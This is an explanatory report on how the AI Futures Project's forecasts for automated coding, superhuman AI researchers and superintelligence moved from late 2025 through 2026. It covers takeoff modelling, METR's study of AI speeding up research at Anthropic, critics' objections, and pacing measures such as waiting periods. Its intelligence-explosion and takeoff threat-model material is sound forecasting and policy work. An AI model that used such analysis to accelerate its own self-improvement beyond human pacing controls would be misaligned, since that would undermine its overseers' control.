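At the end of December 2025, the group replaced both April methods and the separate takeoff calculation with a single model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AC is somewhat less demanding than the SC, which also had to be much faster and cheaper.

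The first stage, automating coding, still starts from METR's time-horizon trend. The forecaster chooses the horizon an AC would need, and the model converts this into effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms. The model then simulates how fast effective compute will grow. Limits on chips, investment, energy and recruitment can slow that growth, and help from AI can speed it up. Successive doublings of the time horizon can also get easier or harder.

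In the second stage, AIs acquire research taste until they match the best human researcher and count as superhuman AI researchers (SARs). The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding helps, how good the AIs' taste already is when coding is automated, and how quickly their taste improves.

The third stage is the intelligence explosion, in which AIs do all the research and improve themselves. Whether it speeds up depends largely on a race between better taste and scarcer ideas. In Lifland's median case, each doubling of effective compute gives AIs 0.248 doublings of research taste, but finding further improvements takes 0.315 doublings more research effort. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speedup would take

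2^(0.315/0.248 − 1) ≈ 1.2

times as long as the one before. In the April takeoff model each doubling took only about 0.7 times as long. The difference is large: with a ratio of 0.7, infinitely many doublings would fit into little more than three times the length of the first, but with a ratio of 1.2 the process keeps slowing down.

AI Futures Project attributes most of this change to a new estimate of how quickly AIs improve at research taste, based on how fast AIs have moved through the human range on other measures. This is better evidence than the April model used, although relying on it means assuming that taste will improve as those other skills did. The estimate is also very uncertain. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of the simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the April model.

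Unlike the old model, the new one also lets the company's supply of compute grow during takeoff. Takeoff can therefore continue even if better taste alone would not sustain it, which makes very slow takeoffs less likely. The median takeoff is longer than the old median of about a year, but the model still gives a 38% chance of a takeoff that fast. Lifland thought the model's takeoffs were somewhat too slow, because it leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy, so he raised the chance of getting from AC to superintelligence within three years from 43% to 60%.

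### Why coding automation came out three to five years later

With every quantity set to Lifland's median value, the April time-horizon method gave a superhuman coder (SC) in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new model gave December 2031, about five years later than the superexponential result. AI Futures Project breaks down that five-year difference as follows.

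| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Less speedup from AI before the SC | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower expected growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting the compute needed for experiments | about 1 year |

The first row combines diminishing returns with lower estimates of how much AI helps before it can do all the coding. About half of the reduction in those estimates came from fixing the code error, and the other half from dropping an optimistic assumption about how the speedup grows. In the second row, 0.6 years came from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than the April model had predicted. This is about an eighth of the five-year shift, and the only part that the group traces directly to new measurements of AI. Most of the shift came from repairing the model, so the later date alone does not show that AI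 slowed down dramatically.

Lifland's own forecast moved much less than the model's. In April he had already put the SC in 2030, later than the model did. In December he put the AC in mid-2032, again later than the model's late 2030, to allow for unknown errors and a possible shortage of training data. But he put AGI about a year and a half earlier than the model did, because he thought the model's takeoff was too slow. This gave his January median of 2035.

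Kokotajlo had more trouble accepting the result. He felt intuitively that an AC was less than five years away, and he expected roughly the events of *AI 2027*, a year or two later. He still mostly followed the model and only widened the range around its median, giving a 9% chance of AGI by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

He also leaned against the April forecast's interpretation of the recent speedup in time horizons as evidence for superexponential growth, partly because progress on other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones where nobody expected superexponential growth. He thought a more likely cause was that companies had started scaling up RL in 2024 from a small share of their training compute. Once RL takes up most of that compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, so he expected progress to fall back towards its long-run rate. This fits Greenblatt's suggestion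 of a one-time bump. But Kokotajlo still thought that RL on far more varied and much longer tasks might automate nearly all AI research, even if RL stopped growing unusually fast.

The new model left the shape of the curve uncertain. With Kokotajlo's other estimates unchanged, replacing superexponential with exponential growth moved the AC five years later, to 2034. If he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months, the AC arrived in 2030. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the model's sensitivity to this shape. The model has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative, yet the one that controls how quickly doublings get easier can by itself move the AC from 2028 to 2049. The extra detail corrected real mistakes, but the date still depended heavily on this parameter, which nobody could measure well.

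### Grading the predictions for 2025

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) used a different method in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, comparing the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened by February 2026. They scored the pace of progress on each numerical prediction, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. Combining these scores, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

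If that pace continues, the takeoff that the scenario spreads over 2027 would instead run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The scenario clearly overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair real software. It had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score reached only 74.5%, with Claude Opus 4.1. Participants in a survey were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of the year when the actual figure was 81%. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside review from autumn 2025, rated the scenario's forecast more favorably. It listed Opus 4.1 at 80% and counted Claude Sonnet 4.5's 82% in September as a near hit, about a month late. Developers often publish a second, higher score for runs with extra computing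 power, which may explain the different scores for Opus 4.1.

Revenue was ahead of schedule, with OpenAI reaching about $20 billion a year, compared with $18 billion in the story. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, but the story had a company worth that much in June. Compute was mostly on schedule, although Lifland and Kokotajlo thought no company had done a training run much larger than GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025.

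The 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical simulation in which the SC arrives in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty curve that the group had published with the scenario. By the first comparison, the measure behind the timelines model was still on course for the scenario's date, but this is weak evidence for 2027 because superexponential and exponential curves differ little in their first year.

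Most of the descriptive predictions held up. Agents became useful for coding but remained unreliable, and people rarely used general "personal assistant" agents. The race was closer than in the story, with the leading US company zero to two months ahead instead of three to nine.

*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* reports that averaging the individual predictions gives an overall figure of 75%, but seven of the 15 predictions concern compute. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category, since the main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of compute. This choice is sensible, and it makes their predictions look worse.

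A post on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the average hid the most important failure. The scenario's takeoff depends on AI speeding up AI research, and on that measure the score was only 17%. Kokotajlo replied that the group had since lowered its estimate of the speedup in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for April, so there seemed to have been almost no progress, although the speedup had grown about as fast as expected from a lower start. (Lifland described the figure as a pace 17% slower than predicted, which would be a score of 83% and does not fit Kokotajlo's explanation.)

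Given Kokotajlo's reply, 17% is a poor guide to the rate of progress. But he still put research automation about eight months behind the scenario, and said both the old and new estimates of the speedup were educated guesses. A commenter on the same post raised a more basic difficulty. The scenario describes fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then a sudden acceleration, so success in predicting the first part is little evidence that the second will happen.

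In August 2026, the group rechecked the pace of progress and put it at roughly 70% to 90% of what AI 2027 had predicted. At 75%, the AC would arrive in mid-2027. Some of the increase from the earlier 65% was real, because revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario and valuations had caught up with it. But the group had also dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the missed one for SWE-bench, so the two estimates are not directly comparable. The speedup of research remained well behind the scenario. The largest miss was public attention to AI, which has little bearing on how fast AI improves.

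### The newspapers and the title

After the December model came out, several newspapers reported that the authors had postponed their forecast. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The forecast had moved later, but AI Futures Project objected that *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, *The Washington Post* and the *Daily Mirror* had compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. Going from 2027 to December 2030 looks like a delay of well over three years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years.

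The same papers treated the date on the model's website as Kokotajlo's view, although the site used Lifland's estimates by default. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. The group acknowledged that it had not shown its old medians or its new mode prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's estimates.

The title made such mistakes more likely, because by publication every author's median was later than 2027. One reader who discussed an early check of the scenario complained that this made the story awkward to evaluate, and understood the authors to mean that events in it moved faster than even their most likely case. One of the authors answered that the story was faster than their medians but close to most of their modes. That is a fair defense of setting the story in 2027, but the year is more misleading in the title, because most people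 will take it as the authors' central forecast. The authors kept the title and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword.

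## Why the forecasts moved earlier again in 2026

In January 2026 Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians were later than at any time since *AI 2027* appeared. Both men then moved them earlier in April, in response to new time horizons; in August, when they switched to a different measure; and in November, in response to a study of how fast Anthropic was improving its AI.

### April: shorter doubling times

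In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for TED-AI moved about a year and a half earlier.

Kokotajlo and Lifland said they moved their forecasts earlier partly because METR had revised its set of tasks, and the new version showed faster growth. Three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had also kept up the fast trend that began in 2024. The two therefore shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an AC would need from three years to one.

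The shorter doubling time probably mattered most. Taking 1.5 months off each doubling shortens ten doublings by 15 months. Lowering the requirement from three years to one removes about 1.6 doublings, or a little over six months at Kokotajlo's new rate.

However, the trend was getting harder to measure, because the best models could do nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR had only estimated how long people would need for many of the longest ones. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted a 50% horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By early March, as Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR had already estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

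It was also unclear how long the fast growth would last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the revised data, put growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The post predicted, as Kokotajlo had in December, that growth would slow once RL took up a sizable share of compute, in 2026 or 2027. The April data showed no slowdown yet but could not rule out a later one.

Besides benchmarks, the group cited the revenue of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which was earning over $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

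### Greenblatt on tasks that are easy to check

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt's sceptical reading of GPT-5 helped push Kokotajlo's forecast later. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Greenblatt raised his own probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to a little under 30%.

His main finding was about software tasks whose results an AI can easily check and that need no new ideas, such as writing a replacement for an existing program. He estimated that 50% time horizons on these tasks were about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, though he had expected them to be four times as long. That put the 50% horizon of the best public models between a month and several years. He thought their horizon at 90% reliability was much shorter.

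Greenblatt tested this with a system he had written for coordinating many AI agents. He judged that the agents did 3 to 12 months of useful human work on two very large software projects. They wrote tests and then improved the program against those tests for as long as necessary. An agent can make many bad decisions this way and still finish, because the tests reveal its mistakes. He concluded that growth on such tasks was already superexponential, as Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed in April 2025 without a measurement to support it.

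The gains did not carry over well to other work. Greenblatt also gave the agents an AI research task on which earlier researchers had found most of the easy improvements, and the agents made between a few days' and just over a week's worth of progress. They were poor at finding and choosing ideas, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. He thought research taste improved mainly through pretraining or RL in the same field, and transferred poorly between fields.

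He also distinguished between tasks that an AI can check for itself as it works and tasks that only the developer can check, during training. Both kinds suit RL, but he thought AIs were much better at the first kind. Much of the long horizon therefore seems to come from testing and retrying during the task, which will not help where the AI has no easy way to test its work. This supports FutureSearch's view that feedback loops were the most underestimated gap in the April 2025 model. AI research could still speed up a lot, because by Greenblatt's account much of it needs more engineering than inspiration.

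### August: from time horizons to coding uplift

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their method, now preferring coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, to time horizon. They explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The forecast date also still depended heavily on how superexponential the time horizon trend was. It is easier to say how much uplift an AC would provide, and the shape of the uplift curve matters less because fewer doublings remain, but uplift is harder to measure.

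Their simple version of the method needs only three numbers. An uplift of 1x means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the part above 1. Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time of (uplift − 1) at 5 months, and the uplift of an AC at 20x. The part above 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19:

log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counting from August 2026, the AC arrives in May 2028.

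Kokotajlo's 2x was a compromise between widely differing estimates. A METR study of developers had found 1.04x to 1.2x, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Greenblatt had privately estimated 1.7x for AI research labour as a whole. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 gave an average answer of 4x.

The estimate of the doubling time relied even more on reports from Anthropic's staff. The uplift they reported had risen from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so the gain above 1x had grown twelvefold, doubling about every two months. The 4x figure was for Claude Mythos Preview, which was ahead of Anthropic's usual trend, and correcting for that lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

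Different choices move the date by two years:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4x, from Anthropic's survey | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 4x | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2x, Kokotajlo's estimate | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2x, the top of METR's range | 5 months | May 2029 |

The forecasters knew that staff probably exaggerated, but argued that this would distort the doubling time only if the exaggeration had grown. That is a reasonable defence of the trend, but the surveys were weak evidence in other ways. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and criticised its small sample and the way the company had framed the questions. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt explained that a literal 4x would mean AI was as useful as having every employee do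 everything, including thinking and attending meetings, four times as fast, which he thought very unlikely. There was also good reason to distrust such answers after the trial in which developers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

The full model combined the uplift method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on the leading AI company's revenue. In this model, uplift could also grow faster as coding automation neared completion. The table shows the resulting all-things-considered forecasts for the AC, including the first from Brendan Halstead, a member of the group.

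| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs to each without calculating the results, but one person's guesses are unlikely to be fully independent, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the date than it seems. The group also specified that its forecasts now assumed AI would advance as fast as technically feasible. Earlier forecasts had been vague about this, which makes small shifts between them hard to interpret.

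### November: METR's study of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR accepted no payment, only free use of Anthropic's models. Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

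The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. A Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), reports that AECI rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR estimated that the growth rate had increased by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

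Other ways of analysing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that this was lower because Anthropic's earlier scores might understate how good its models were, or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, but that unreleased internal models ruled this out.

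METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other causes had probably contributed when it began in late 2025. Outsiders cannot check much of this reasoning. According to a note at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. METR added that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

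Cotra, who had not worked on the study or seen the full version, compared it with Anthropic's safety policy. Under that policy, progress meets the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" if capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed this threshold.

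### How the study changed the forecast

Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's figures lead to about the same number. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of that is due to AI:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

This effect is much larger than that of making employees 1.7 times as productive, because labour is only one input to research. Lifland and colleagues calculated that it put AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had less than a 4% chance even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, which was the most aggressive.

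How surprising the result was depends on which of METR's estimates is right. If the pace had risen by a factor of only 1.4, the same calculation would give about 1.3, which Mowshowitz says is the top of the range Greenblatt had expected for 2026.

The group then forecast the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which it now defined as an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. It tried several methods:

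| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AIs' research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model of self-improving software | During 2027 |
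| Keep only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7x speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing because it comes from a small minority of extreme simulations. In a typical one, AIs had already matched the median human researcher's taste by September 2026. When Lifland and colleagues also required the speedup to have been 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2x in May to 1.7x in November is slower than those simulations usually show. They examined why their model had missed the acceleration but reached no firm conclusion. The simpler methods avoid this problem, and most still give 2027, but they are not independent because most rely on data from the same company.

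All the contributors now thought an SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The contributors also gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. Mowshowitz thought the forecasts had moved in the right direction but somewhat too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of an SAR in 2027 a little under 50%.

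### Tadepalli's objections

Karthik Tadepalli wrote an explainer that largely supported METR's findings, but later had doubts. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the evidence for a speedup from AI is weaker than it looks, and that we could infer little about superintelligence even from a real speedup.

One objection is that METR ruled out training compute as the main cause, but not the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli expects that Anthropic sharply increased its experimental compute, because more productive researchers can make better use of it. In a model of Greenblatt's, doubling experimental compute relative to its trend would by itself make progress 1.24 times as fast. That would account for about a third of a 1.9-fold acceleration, which is enough to cast doubt on METR's 80%. Tadepalli suspects that experimental compute mattered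 as much as AI assistance, but that would require more than a doubling.

Another objection is to the staff's own reports of their speedup, which Anthropic's employees put at up to 12x by October in informal Slack polls. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence, but Tadepalli and Cotra had both used them to show that AI assistance could explain the whole acceleration. Tadepalli had assumed a 7x speedup of research labour, which in Greenblatt's model makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast. He later calculated that a 7x speedup implies Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than its best AI models.

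OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the newest models instead of going back to GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speedup of only about 1.3x, and overall progress about 1.1 times as fast. The comparison understates AI's total contribution because GPT-5.2 was already useful, and OpenAI's experience may differ from Anthropic's. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. Still, a question about what people would give up is harder to answer carelessly than one asking for a speedup multiple.

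Together, these two objections account for an acceleration of about 1.4 times (1.24 × 1.12). That matches METR's estimate for all developers but is well below the 1.9 for Anthropic alone. Tadepalli also doubts that AI assistance is decisive, because Google DeepMind caught up on public benchmarks in the autumn with weaker internal models, although he allows that the company may still be behind internally.

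His objection to the last step, from SAR to TED-AI, does not depend on any of these numbers. METR studied how fast AI was improving at well-specified tasks and how much it helped AI research, so its findings give no reason to abandon the belief that other professions need data AI companies can't easily collect. Greenblatt's observation that taste transfers poorly between fields also supports the objection. In March he estimated a median of about 1.75 years between AI parity in AI research, a weaker milestone than SAR, and TED-AI. The group's 35% to 65% probability of TED-AI before 2028 requires a much faster transition, and the November evidence is far less relevant to that transition than to SAR.

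### Anthropic's delay

The November forecasts assume no deliberate slowdown, but at the end of that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that, according to the group's model, this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. The effect is so small because Anthropic's research continues during the delay.

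Waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop its successors, have a larger effect because they interrupt AI's acceleration of AI research. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout takeoff would delay the SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. Amodei proposed a law requiring 60 to 90 days. Lifland expects that such a rule, if applied to every model improvement from January 2027, would delay the SAR by about two months and TED-AI by three and a half to five months.
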